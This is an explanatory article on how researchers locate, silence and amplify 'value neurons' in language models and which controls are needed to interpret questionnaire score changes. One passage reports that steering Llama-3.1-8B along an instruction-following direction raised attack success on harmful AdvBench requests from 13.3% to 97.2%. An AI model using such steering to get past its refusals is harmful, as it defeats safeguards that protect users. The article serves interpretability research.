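# Silencing and amplifying value neurons in language models, and the controls needed to interpret the results

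## Value neurons, value questionnaires and the question to be answered

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it computes each token from the activity of many thousands of neurons. Value neurons are the few whose activity researchers have linked to the expression of a particular human value, such as benevolence or power. To test the link, researchers silence or amplify these neurons, give the model a value questionnaire that psychologists designed for people, and compare its score with that of the unchanged model.

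To produce a questionnaire score, the model has to read a sentence, compare it with something, and pick a label from a scale. An intervention that disrupts any of these steps can change the score, even if it does not affect any value. A neuron that a selection method has linked to a value is therefore only a *candidate* value neuron until someone has tested it. The target value is the one whose candidate neurons the researchers change, and all others are non-target values.

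### Neurons as terms in a sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For every token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer reads this list and adds to it. Part of each layer, called attention, moves information between tokens. The other part, the feed-forward block or MLP, works on each token separately, and the neurons are its units. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, write what the block adds to the stream as a sum with one term per neuron:

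Δx = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₘwₘ, where aᵢ = σ(x · uᵢ)

Here x is the stream as the block receives it and uᵢ is the input vector of neuron i. The product x · uᵢ is large when the stream matches the pattern in uᵢ, and the function σ turns it into the neuron's activation aᵢ. The activation then scales the output vector wᵢ. Training fixes uᵢ and wᵢ, so only the activation varies from token to token. (In Llama and Qwen models the activation is itself a product of two such terms, but the block's output is still a sum of this form.)

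An example with three neurons and a stream of two numbers shows what an intervention does. Suppose the first number makes the model more likely to answer "very much like me" to a question about kindness, and the second helps it keep to the answer format.

| Neuron | Activation | Output vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | 0.5 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | 1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
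| Sum | | | (1, 2) |

Setting the activation of neuron 1 to zero changes the sum to (−1, 2), and tripling it gives (5, 2). Neither edit changes the second number. Silencing neuron 3 gives (2, 1), which favours the kind answer more but weakens adherence to the format, and silencing that neuron cannot produce one effect without the other. Later layers apply their own functions to the altered stream, so the effect on the final answer need not be proportional to the change in the sum.

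Silencing a neuron, generally called ablation, means replacing its activation with zero, with its average, or with its activation on another input. Amplifying a neuron means multiplying its activation by a factor above 1 or setting it to a high number. In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count 14,336 neurons in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and link fewer than 0.4% of them to values.

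### Schwartz's ten values

Most of this work takes its list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory treats values as broad goals that guide people across situations and differ in importance from person to person. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) sets out ten basic values in four higher-order groups. The table lists them in order around a circle, so the last row adjoins the first.

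| Value | Goal | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Understanding and protecting all people and nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
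| Power | Control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success through showing competence | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |

Values next to each other on the circle are compatible, and values opposite each other conflict. For example, Schwartz writes in *Basic Human Values* that seeking success for oneself (achievement) tends to get in the way of helping others who need it (benevolence), but is compatible with seeking authority over others (power). Similarly, pursuing novelty undermines old customs, while tradition and conformity are compatible because both involve submitting to outside expectations.

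The boundaries between values are partly a matter of convenience, since the theory treats the circle as a continuum, like the colour circle. A later version divides it into 19 narrower values. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested that version on 53,472 people in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* and found all 19 values in the predicted order.

Language models do not automatically show the same pattern. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave a Schwartz questionnaire to six models and found that a plain prompt did not produce human-like correlations between values. The correlations were much closer to human ones when the prompt told the model to answer as a person who holds a stated value. The circle is therefore a reasonable guide to which values might move together under an intervention, but a model's values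 need not follow it.

### From prompt to score

The usual instrument is Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Each item is a short portrait that describes what matters to a person without using the word "value", and respondents rate how similar that person is to them. One common version, the PVQ-40, has 40 two-sentence portraits and measures the ten basic values. The revised version, the PVQ-RR, has 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each of the 19 narrower values, and researchers can also regroup its items to measure the original ten.

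Schwartz and Cieciuch code the answers from 1 to 6: not like me at all, not like me, a little like me, moderately like me, like me, very much like me. Four of the six labels express some similarity and two deny it. The designers chose this imbalance because people tend to see calling a value important as the socially desirable answer, and they wanted the finest distinctions where most answers fall.

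In their basic prompt, Rozen and colleagues instruct the model to rate from 1 to 6 how much each described person is like it, without explaining its reasons. One of the 57 portraits describes a person to whom it is important "to take care of people he/she is close to", which is one of three items for the caring side of benevolence. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token and writes, say, "5". Suppose it gives the other two caring items a 6 and a 4. The raw score is the mean of the three, 5.0. The researchers then subtract the mean of all the answers in the same conversation. If that mean is 4.2, the centred score is +0.8, so the model rates caring 0.8 points above its average answer.

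Centring matters because respondents use scales differently. Without it, a model that answers "like me" to nearly everything would appear to hold every value strongly. Scoring methods vary between research groups, however. Han and colleagues have the model answer with the verbal labels. They then average the scores over three prompt templates and report how far the result moves from the unchanged model's score.

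Values can also be measured from free-form answers. The model writes a few sentences in reply to an item or a described situation, and a second language model, the judge, rates how strongly the text expresses the value. Han and colleagues do this for the PVQ-40, with GPT-4o as the judge and a scale from 0 to 10. Su and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 5 and G-EVAL, which averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. For example, if the judge assigns 70% to a 4 and 30% to a 5, the score is 4.3. Su and colleagues argue that a model's self-rating on a portrait about wanting to be rich reveals little about its underlying orientation, whereas its reply to a concrete dilemma shows what it would recommend.

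The judge also makes errors. Han and colleagues found 91.5% agreement between GPT-4o-mini and three human annotators on 300 items. On the harder task of deciding which of two replies expresses a value more strongly, with ties allowed, different judge models agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.44 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

The two formats can also respond differently to the same intervention. Han and colleagues added a direction associated with the target value to the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B, which edits the whole stream rather than single neurons. Averaged over the ten values in English, the questionnaire score rose by 1.86 on a scale that spans five points, while the free-form score rose by 1.03 on a scale that spans ten. The starting scores may explain some of this gap, but it suggests that a model's choice of label is easier to shift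 than the content of what it writes.

### A benevolence score that falls by one point

If a research group silenced 50 candidate neurons for benevolence and the model's raw benevolence score fell from 5.0 to 4.0, at least four explanations would fit the result.

The obvious explanation is that the value changed. The model would then rate itself as less like people who look after their friends and give less caring advice to someone whose friend is in trouble, but would still read and reason as before. Tests of value content check this most directly, since a changed value should affect the model's answers wherever the meaning of a question involves benevolence, however the question is worded.

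The benevolence score may also have fallen because silencing 50 neurons made the model less competent overall. The model may misread the portraits or misuse the rating scale, and a score that started high could then drift toward the middle. Competence checks, such as the model's error in predicting ordinary text or its score on a knowledge test, can detect this damage. Silencing 50 randomly chosen neurons for comparison shows how much of the fall any similar loss would cause. A dose-response curve also shows whether the benevolence score already changes at doses too weak to harm the model.

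The intervention may have shifted all the answers. If it makes the model choose one label lower on every item, the scores for benevolence and power both fall by a point. This shift is visible in the scores for the non-target values. In the worked example above, the raw benevolence score would drop from 5.0 to 4.0 and the overall mean from 4.2 to 3.2, so the centred score would stay at +0.8. A group that reported only the raw benevolence score would appear to have found a large effect even though the model's priorities had not changed.

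The last explanation is that the neurons serve something broader than benevolence, such as judging whether things are good or bad, or doing what a prompt asks. The control is to apply the same intervention to questions that need the broader ability but aren't about values.

There is some evidence for this last possibility. Han and colleagues compared two directions in the residual stream for each value: one from replies in which the model expressed the value unasked, the other from replies to a prompt telling it to hold the value. The difference between the two was similar across all ten values. They then shifted Llama-3.1-8B's activations along the average difference while prompting it to comply with harmful requests. On AdvBench, a set of such requests, the share of successful attacks rose from 13.3% to 97.2%. The search for values had in part found a mechanism for obeying instructions.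 Yet amplifying the neurons that aligned with the prompted side still raised questionnaire scores for the target values, by 0.66 points on average in English for Qwen2.5-7B. A study that used only the questionnaire could easily have reported them as value neurons.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. If random sets of 50 neurons lower the benevolence score by 0.4 on average, then about 0.6 of the imagined one-point drop could be specific to the candidates, and even that may reflect both benevolence and something broader.

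### Needed, or enough

Silencing a set of neurons tests necessity, while amplifying it tests sufficiency. If the score falls when researchers silence the set, the model needed those neurons, at their ordinary activations, to produce its ordinary score. If the score rises when they amplify the set, the extra activation was enough to change the model's answers. Han and colleagues describe their own amplification as a test of sufficiency.

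A neuron can be sufficient to produce an answer without being necessary for it. Suppose that neurons A and B each add 2 to the score for "like me" when active, and that the model gives this answer whenever the score exceeds 1. If a portrait activates both neurons, silencing A leaves the score at 2 and the answer doesn't change. Yet on a portrait that activates neither, setting A to a high value would be enough to produce "like me". Silencing a neuron may therefore have no effect only because another neuron can produce the same answer.

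Conversely, a neuron can change the score when silenced but not when amplified. Suppose neuron C helps the model identify the task as comparing the portrait with itself. Without C, the ratings become meaningless and the score changes, so it depends on C. But amplifying C tenfold does not make the portrait any more like the model, so the score stays the same. Neurons that help with reading digits or following a list of items could pass the ablation test in the same way for all ten values.

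Amplification can also push neurons outside their normal range. Han and colleagues multiply activations by 7 in Qwen2.5-7B and by 2 in Llama-3.1-8B. A higher score at seven times the usual activation shows that the intervention works, but it gives little evidence about whether the model relies on those neurons without intervention. Su and colleagues reject plain silencing as meaningless for values. They amplify the neurons linked to a value and suppress those linked to its opposite in a single edit, so a change in the score cannot be attributed to either half alone. Their dismissal of silencing seems too strong, because silencing is still the direct way to test whether a model depends on particular neurons at their ordinary activations.

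The starting score also limits what each test can detect. *Value Portrait* (2025) measured 44 models with items built from real user queries and found that most of them ranked benevolence, security and self-direction highest. A model that already scores 5.5 on benevolence can rise by only half a point but fall by four and a half, so amplification may look ineffective even when silencing produces a large change. The rival explanations apply to amplification too, because an edit that makes the model answer "very much like me" to every portrait also raises its benevolence score.

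## How neurons are chosen, silenced and amplified

The selection rule determines which neurons are listed as candidate value neurons, and the change in the questionnaire score depends on how the edit alters each activation. ValueLocate, the method of Su and colleagues, selects neurons by when they are active. Two other methods select them by the direction of their output vectors.

### ValueLocate: selection by activity

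For each of Schwartz's four higher-order values, Su and colleagues first have GPT-4o write 80 descriptions of a person who holds the value and 80 of a person with the opposite outlook. The model under study then receives a description followed by a question about an everyday dilemma, and answers as that person.

For every prompt, Su and colleagues add up a neuron's activations over all the tokens and record only whether the total is above zero. The share of prompts with a positive total is the neuron's activation probability. They call it p⁺ for prompts that describe the value and p⁻ for prompts that describe its opposite, and they select on the difference:

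δ = p⁺ − p⁻

Suppose a neuron's total is positive on 640 of 1,000 self-transcendent prompts and on 600 of 1,000 selfish ones. Then δ is 4%, above the 3% threshold, so the neuron counts as supporting self-transcendence. A neuron with a δ of −3% or lower counts as opposing it. ValueLocate leaves the others unchanged.

Because δ depends only on the sign of the total, a neuron whose activation doubles on every self-transcendent prompt gets a δ of zero if its total was already positive. Conversely, a neuron whose total is close to zero can pass after a very small change. Some neurons could also pass by chance. Su and colleagues' dataset has about 3,750 instances per higher-order group. If each side of the contrast had that many independent prompts, a neuron with a true activation probability of 50% on both sides would still show a gap of 3 percentage points or more about 1% of the time. Most neurons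 probably have activation probabilities closer to 0% or 100%, where chance gaps are smaller. But the method selects fewer than 0.4% of neurons, so even a low rate of chance passes could matter.

Role-play itself should cancel out, since the model plays a character on both sides of the contrast, but differences in style may not. The prompt tells the model to adopt the described person's tone and attitude as well as their perspective, and a generous person and a selfish one are likely to differ in warmth and vocabulary. The summed activations also include those from the description itself. A neuron that responds to gentle wording could therefore be selected even if it plays no part in how the model weighs other people's interests. Su and colleagues reduced this problem by telling GPT-4o to keep the value's keywords out of the descriptions. A stricter contrast would describe a ruthless person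 in warm language and a generous person in cold language, and keep only the neurons whose activations track the value.

### NeVA and value vectors: selection by direction

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, call their method NeVA. It starts with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state. For each value and layer, the probe takes the residual stream h at the last token of a short text and estimates the probability that the text expresses the value:

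P = sigmoid(W · h + b)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability, and training sets the direction W and the constant b. The data consist of 100 pairs of texts for each value. The two texts in a pair share a context but differ in the value. In one pair, a school principal either starts an anti-bullying programme or decides against it. Yang and colleagues train on 70% of the data and keep only the probes that classify more than 95% of the rest correctly.

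NeVA then computes the cosine between each neuron's output vector and W. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. In each layer, the method keeps a fixed share of neurons, usually the 3% with the largest absolute cosines. Those with a positive cosine are value-aligned, and those with a negative one are value-opposed. Yang and colleagues edit layers 11 to 26 of Llama-3-8B, where 3% is about 430 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer.

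Han and colleagues get their directions from the model's own replies. They collected 26,334 real user queries related to Schwartz's values and had the model answer them, once without a system prompt and once with one telling it to hold the target value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies by whether they express the value. The direction, called a value vector, is the average residual stream over the replies that express it minus the average over those that don't. Each value gets two vectors, an intrinsic one from the replies without a system prompt and a prompted one from the replies with it.

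Han and colleagues project every neuron's output vector onto the plane spanned by the two vectors and keep the neurons with the longest projections, for example the top 15%, which is about 2,150 per layer in Llama-3.1-8B. They then classify these neurons by angle. A neuron is "shared" if its projection lies within 30 degrees of the main axis common to both vectors, and "unique" to one mechanism if it lies within 30 degrees of the axis that separates them. They exclude neurons that fit neither description.

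A cosine and a projection can rank the same neurons differently. Take a value direction of (1, 0) and two neurons:

| Neuron | Output vector | Cosine with the value direction | Length of projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| B | (1, 3) | 0.32 | 1 |

NeVA would choose A, whose output is weak but points almost entirely along the value direction. Selection by projection would choose B, which moves the stream further along the value direction but also moves it three times as far along another direction, so amplifying B is more likely to have side effects. Neither rule accounts for whether the neuron is ever active on a question about values.

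Rules that keep a fixed share of neurons also return some even when none are closely related to the value. In Llama-3-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, the top 3% would have absolute cosines above roughly 0.034 even if all the output vectors pointed in random directions. A published list of neurons should therefore include their cosines.

The content of the probe directions matters as much as how neurons are matched to them. Yang and colleagues translated each direction into the words it makes more likely. For conformity, these include "compliance" and "adherence", which fit the value. But for universalism, nine of the ten words are forms of "universal", and for self-direction, several are forms of "self". The probes for these two values may partly track the value's name instead of the concern behind it. For benevolence, the words include "kindness" and "Volunteers", along with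 fragments of computer code.

Value vectors may capture the topic of the conversation as well as the value. Han and colleagues' example of a reply that expresses achievement is advice on getting a higher salary, and their example of one that does not is advice on separating self-worth from productivity. The two replies answer different questions, and one is a numbered list while the other is running text. Averaging over thousands of replies should remove chance differences in layout, but not a topic that regularly accompanies the value. The prompted vectors also capture keywords, in addition to the general tendency to obey instructions.

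A direction can classify texts accurately even if the model doesn't use it. Han and colleagues trained probes on the same activations as their intrinsic vectors, and the probes reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of about 0.95. But adding the probe direction to the stream raised PVQ scores by only 1.72 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.88 in Llama-3.1-8B, while adding the difference in averages raised them by 2.41 and 1.45.

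Different selection rules are likely to produce different lists of neurons. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared two established methods for estimating how much each neuron matters to a task. For the same task, the two methods' sets of neurons had an average overlap of only 0.16, on a scale from 0 (no shared neurons) to 1 (identical sets). The tasks were arithmetic, logic and question answering, but there is little reason to expect better agreement on values. "The benevolence neurons of Llama" therefore means the neurons that one rule selected using one set of texts.

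### What each edit does to an activation

ValueLocate treats supporting and opposing neurons very differently. For an activation m, the edited activation is:

- m × (1 + δγ) if δ is 3% or more,
- the smaller of 0 and m if δ is −3% or less,
- m otherwise.

The factor γ sets the strength of the amplification, and Su and colleagues usually set it to 2. A supporting neuron at the threshold (δ = 0.03) is multiplied by 1 + 0.03 × 2 = 1.06, so an activation of 2 becomes 2.12. An opposing neuron with the same activation drops to 0. Suppression therefore changes the activation about 17 times as much as amplification does (2 versus 0.12). The two changes would be equal at a δ of 0.5.

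Suppressing the opposing neurons could therefore cause most of the change, which would make the edit closer to an ablation than to an amplification. How much each half of the edit contributes also depends on the number of neurons in it, their output vectors, and how often the opposing neurons are positive without the edit. There is some evidence that amplification contributes, because Su and colleagues' scores rise with γ, which appears only in the formula for supporting neurons. Setting γ to zero would leave only the suppression and show how much of the change remains. The reverse test would amplify the supporting neurons and leave the opposing ones untouched.

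NeVA's rule takes account of the sign of the activation as well as the sign of the cosine s:

new m = m × (1 + sign(m) × sign(s) × β)

With the usual β of 0.9, the factor is 1.9 when the signs agree and 0.1 when they differ.

| Cosine with the value direction | Activation before | Factor | Activation after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2 | 1.9 | 3.8 | +1.8 |
| Positive | −2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | +1.8 |
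| Negative | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| Negative | −2 | 1.9 | −3.8 | −1.8 |

The change in activation always has size β × |m| and the same sign as the cosine. This raises the activation of neurons that point along W and lowers the activation of neurons that point against it, so both changes move the residual stream toward W. Summed over hundreds of neurons per layer, the edit resembles adding the probe direction to the stream, in an amount that depends on how active the neurons are. A higher value score after this edit is evidence that moving the stream toward W changes the answers. It is weaker evidence that the unedited model uses these neurons to express the value, because the rule would move the stream toward W through any neuron whose output vector is not at right angles to W.

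Han and colleagues scale activations by multiplying them by a constant. At their factor of 7 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.5 becomes 3.5 and −0.5 becomes −3.5. If a neuron points toward the value but has a negative activation on some token, amplification makes it push harder against the value there. The same happens with ValueLocate's factor for supporting neurons, but the effect is small because the factor is only 1.06. Scaling also leaves an activation of zero unchanged, so it cannot switch on a neuron that the prompt did not activate.

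Researchers can set a neuron's activation to a chosen level. Harada and Hamada (2026) did this in *Psychological Concept Neurons* for the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. They gave the model the 60 short statements of a personality questionnaire, each of which belongs to one trait, and asked it to name the trait. For each neuron, they ranked the statements by activation and measured how well the ranking put one trait's statements at the top. They selected the 30% of neurons that scored best for each trait. To promote a trait, they set its neurons to the 99th percentile of their activations on that trait's statements. To suppress a trait, they set its neurons to the 1st percentile of their activations on the other traits' statements.

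Each of these levels is within or close to the range that the neuron reaches on real statements, which is an advantage over multiplying by 7. The combination is less natural, because no ordinary statement would drive 30% of the neurons to near their highest levels at once. Fixing a neuron's level also removes any information it would have carried about the current statement, so a changed answer could come from either the amplification or the lost information.

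### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Ablation produces the same combination of effects. The three kinds of ablation replace the neuron's activation with zero (zero ablation), its average over a set of texts (mean ablation), or its activation on a different input (resampling ablation). Resampling ablation is also called patching when researchers choose the other input deliberately, for instance a question with the opposite answer.

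It helps to write a neuron's activation on a given input as a + d, where a is its average and d is the deviation on that input. Suppose a neuron averages 3.0 over all the PVQ portraits, takes the value 3.1 on a portrait about helping friends, and takes 2.8 on a portrait about being rich. On the friendship portrait, the three ablations have these effects:

| Ablation | New activation | Change | What the model loses |
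|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −3.1 | The average and the deviation |
| Mean | 3.0 | −0.1 | The deviation |
| Resampling from the portrait about being rich | 2.8 | −0.3 | The deviation, replaced by that of another portrait |

Any information the neuron carries about benevolence is in the 0.1 deviation. Zero ablation removes this and also the constant 3.0 that later layers received on every portrait. Those layers learned their functions with the constant present, so removing it gives them a residual stream unlike any that ordinary text produces. This disturbance alone may lower the benevolence score. For this reason, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one that studied value vectors) avoids zero ablation as its main test. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads (the units that make up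 a layer's attention part), also separates the average from the deviation. It still uses zero ablation, but treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the component when it is removed completely.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) made an early systematic comparison of ablation methods in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They divide the damage from an ablation into the loss of the neuron's information and the noise from an unusual activation. If they are right, a replacement close to the neuron's usual level should do the least harm. The methods they tested include peak ablation, which sets a neuron to its most common value. In Mistral 7B, they ablated a random half of the units inside the attention heads and measured next-token accuracy. It fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with mean ablation and 48.0% with zero ablation.

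Resampling did far more damage, leaving accuracy between 18% and 27%. The replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens or model-generated text, all unrelated to the input. Resampling from a closely matched question is a much milder intervention. The experiment also gives limited guidance for MLP neurons because it dealt with attention units, most of which have activations centred on zero.

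More recent comparisons are divided. Han, Andreas and colleagues tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 language and reasoning tasks, replacing MLP activations with those from a minimally different question. They report similar results with mean and zero ablation. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions in five smaller models whether they used zero or mean ablation. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation.

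Mean ablation caused problems in two other studies. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) examined neurons in models that grade other models' answers, and found that mean ablation gave more variable results than zero ablation. In preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation often failed to distinguish one group of heads from another. The mean depends on the texts used to compute it, so a badly chosen reference set can itself disturb the model.

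The results of zero ablation and resampling differ most in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026). Zero ablation of 12 neurons weakened a model's answers about capital cities, but replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons' activations barely changed from question to question.

The size of a neuron's average activation may explain much of this. If the average is close to zero, zero and mean ablation are nearly the same operation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 between the effects of the two ablations in five model families with average activations near zero, but only 0.54 in GPT-2, where averages are often well away from zero. However, that study seems to have used a single average for all units, which would make the two ablations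 agree almost automatically whenever positive and negative activations cancel out across units. Its results don't show whether the choice of ablation matters for an individual neuron with a high average.

For value neurons, resampling between portraits is the most informative choice. If a neuron distinguishes a portrait about helping friends from one about being rich, exchanging its activations between the two should shift the ratings. If only zero ablation shifts them, the neuron probably supplies something the model needs to rate any portrait. But portraits differ in length, so their tokens do not line up. Han, Andreas and colleagues use only pairs of prompts with equal numbers of tokens. Yavuz changes activations only at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

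### When other components compensate

The effect of an ablation can also understate a component's importance. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might be expected to teach it to cope with missing parts. They also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the probability of the token that is currently most likely.

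This second finding suggests how compensation can happen without any backup mechanism. Suppose an early neuron adds 2 to the score for "like me", and a later neuron subtracts half of what earlier components add. The net contribution is 2 − 1 = 1. If researchers silence the early neuron, the later one has nothing to subtract, so the score falls by 1, only half of the early neuron's direct effect. The later neuron would also dampen amplification. Tripling the early neuron's contribution to 6 would raise the net contribution only from 1 to 3.

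*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested for self-repair across ordinary text by ablating individual attention heads. Many later layers compensated for the ablation, but the compensation was imperfect and noisy, and its strength varied from head to head. Part of it came from a small number of MLP neurons that erase the output of earlier components, and these neurons differed between prompts. Researchers therefore cannot measure compensation once and subtract the same amount from every result.

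Both studies removed attention components, so how strongly models compensate for missing value neurons is an open question. Harada and Hamada's edits moved the trait that a probe could read from the model's internal state much more reliably than the trait that the model named in its answer, even when they changed 30% of neurons. They suggest that the model compensates, with processing elsewhere counteracting or diluting the edit, but they did not test this. The selected neurons may instead affect what a probe can read more than what the model uses to answer.

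Other neurons may also be able to do the same job from the start. Yavuz studied questions that need two steps of recall, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and then to the villain Scar. He replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with those from a question about the first step, which often made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. The full set changed the preferred answer in 28 of these two-step chains, and in 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. The effect of a subset was about four-fifths of the sum of its neurons' separate effects.

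If value neurons behave similarly, silencing them one at a time will make each look less important than the group. Silencing larger groups reduces this problem but raises the risk of damaging the model's general abilities.

### Selecting and testing on different items

If a method selects neurons because they fit certain questions, they will tend to look good on those same questions. For example, three of the 57 portraits in the PVQ-RR questionnaire measure the caring side of benevolence. If a neuron ranked the portraits in random order, the chance of these three coming out on top would be 1 in 29,260. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons in its 32 layers, so if every neuron ranked the portraits at random and independently, about 16 would appear to be perfect detectors of caring. They would do no better than any other neuron on three new portraits about caring.

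The problem is worse when researchers select neurons by their effect on the answer, because selecting them already tests for that effect. Han, Andreas and colleagues estimate how much each neuron would change an answer if its activation were replaced with the one from an alternative question, then make that replacement in the top 0.1% of neurons. They exclude the result for the task used to select the neurons, because counting it "would trivially show an effect", and test on the other 45 tasks instead. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average for tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% for tasks in other domains, so some neurons do pass this stricter test.

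Neurons that matter for one example often do not matter for another. Li and Subramani selected the most important 10% of neurons separately for each of 1,000 examples of a task. Neurons that appeared in at least half of these sets made up only about 4% of a typical set. They measured the effect of removing these recurring neurons on 200 further examples not used in the selection. A value study that uses a handful of portraits to select neurons, then tests them on the same portraits, may mostly find neurons that respond to particular sentences.

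The published value studies separate their items to different degrees:

- Yang and colleagues train their probes on pairs of texts and test the edits on 100 separate questions per value.
- Su and colleagues draw 100 test questions per higher-order group from the same dataset that supplied the selection prompts, but also test on the PVQ-40 and another existing set of value questions. They chose the 3% threshold after comparing value scores and text quality at several thresholds, so part of the method was fitted to its results.
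- Harada and Hamada use the same 60 statements to select the neurons, to set the replacement levels and to test the edits.

Han and colleagues select neurons using user queries, not the PVQ, but they then try many combinations of layer and strength on the PVQ and keep the layer with the highest average score. Some of the reported PVQ gain may therefore come from choosing a layer that scored well by chance. In Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen layers for the ten values all lie between 11 and 14, which looks like a real pattern. In Qwen2.5-1.5B they range from 0 to 27, and the two layers chosen for self-direction are 3 and 27. Amplifying shared neurons in the smaller model raised the English PVQ scores slightly but lowered them in all four other languages. A chance choice of layer could explain this, but so could the model's poor command of those languages. The situational dilemmas and the *Value Portrait*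 items are the fairer test of the method because Han and colleagues did not use them for tuning.

A research group can select neurons on texts outside the questionnaire, tune the layer and strength on a second set of texts, and keep the whole questionnaire for the final test. Splitting the questionnaire would leave too few portraits in each half, since each narrow value has only three. The selection texts should also differ in form from the test questions. If the two share a template or came from the same prompt to GPT-4o, a neuron that responds to the template can pass both selection and the final test.

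## How questionnaire scores move when a model is only damaged

Suppose an edit leaves a model's values intact but makes it pick a label for some portraits regardless of what those portraits describe. High scores then tend to fall and low scores tend to rise. A model that started with high benevolence and low power will appear to have become less caring and more interested in control.

### The mixture model

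Let v be the unchanged model's score for a value, L the share of answers that no longer depend on the portrait, and c the average of those empty answers. The remaining answers still average v, so:

new score = (1 − L)v + Lc

change = −L(v − c)

If the model spreads its empty answers evenly over the six labels, c is 3.5. With L = 0.4, four values would move like this:

| Value | Before | After | Change |
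|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 4.64 | −0.76 |
| Security | 4.8 | 4.28 | −0.52 |
| Achievement | 3.6 | 3.56 | −0.04 |
| Power | 2.2 | 2.72 | +0.52 |

No value has changed here. In the 60% of answers that still depend on the portraits, the model's priorities are the same as before.

The empty answers can have an average other than 3.5. For example, if a damaged model falls back on "like me", c is 5. With the same L, its benevolence score would drop only to 5.24 and its power score would rise to 3.32.

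The formula gives a simple way to check for an effect specific to the target value. If L and c are the same for every value, plotting the changes against the baseline scores gives a straight line with slope −L that crosses zero where v equals c. (An edit that lowers every answer by one label gives a flat line instead.) A specific effect would move the target value off this line. If benevolence in the example had fallen by 1.5 points while the other values moved as in the table, damage would explain 0.76 points of the fall, leaving 0.74 unexplained.

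Researchers could fit the line to the nine non-target values and use it to predict the tenth. The prediction is sensitive to errors in the slope when the target value has an extreme baseline, as benevolence often does. If the other nine values average 3.6 and the target's baseline is 5.4, a slope error of 0.1 moves the prediction by 0.18 points. Scores can also depart from the line if the model fails to follow long portraits more often than short ones, or if the intervention really does change the target's neighbours on the value circle.

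Han and colleagues published a result that looks a lot like damage. They amplified three separate sets of neurons in Qwen2.5-1.5B: those shared by the intrinsic and prompted mechanisms, and those unique to each. All three sets raised the average English score for the target values by 0.34 to 0.39 points. In Korean, all three lowered it, by 1.59, 1.58 and 1.40 points. Neurons selected for different roles thus had almost the same effect in Korean, and they lowered a score that amplification was meant to raise. Evenly spread random answers would average 3.5, so they could explain the 1.59-point fall only if the score had started at 5.09 or higher. If damage caused the fall, the answers probably clustered at the "not like me" end of the scale.

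### Why high baselines go with small gains

Across values and several models, Han and colleagues also found that the unchanged model's PVQ score correlated negatively with the effect of adding the value vector to the residual stream (−0.66 for intrinsic vectors and −0.74 for prompted ones). They interpret this as a ceiling effect, since a model that already scores high has little room to rise. In their example, a team leader must decide whether to ask a struggling colleague to work overtime, and the unchanged model already suggests flexible hours and a lighter workload.

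A ceiling does predict a negative correlation. If the edit turns a share L of the answers into "very much like me", the score for a value with baseline v changes by L(6 − v), which is the damage formula with c = 6. Damage and a ceiling therefore produce the same slope, but their lines cross zero at different baselines. For a value with a baseline of 5 and an L of 0.4, the ceiling account predicts a rise of 0.4 points, while random answering predicts a fall of 0.6.

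A correlation coefficient gives neither the slope nor the crossing point. If every value lay exactly on the damage line, the correlation would be −1 whether L was 0.01 or 0.9. A scatter plot with a fitted line would show both the slope and the crossing point.

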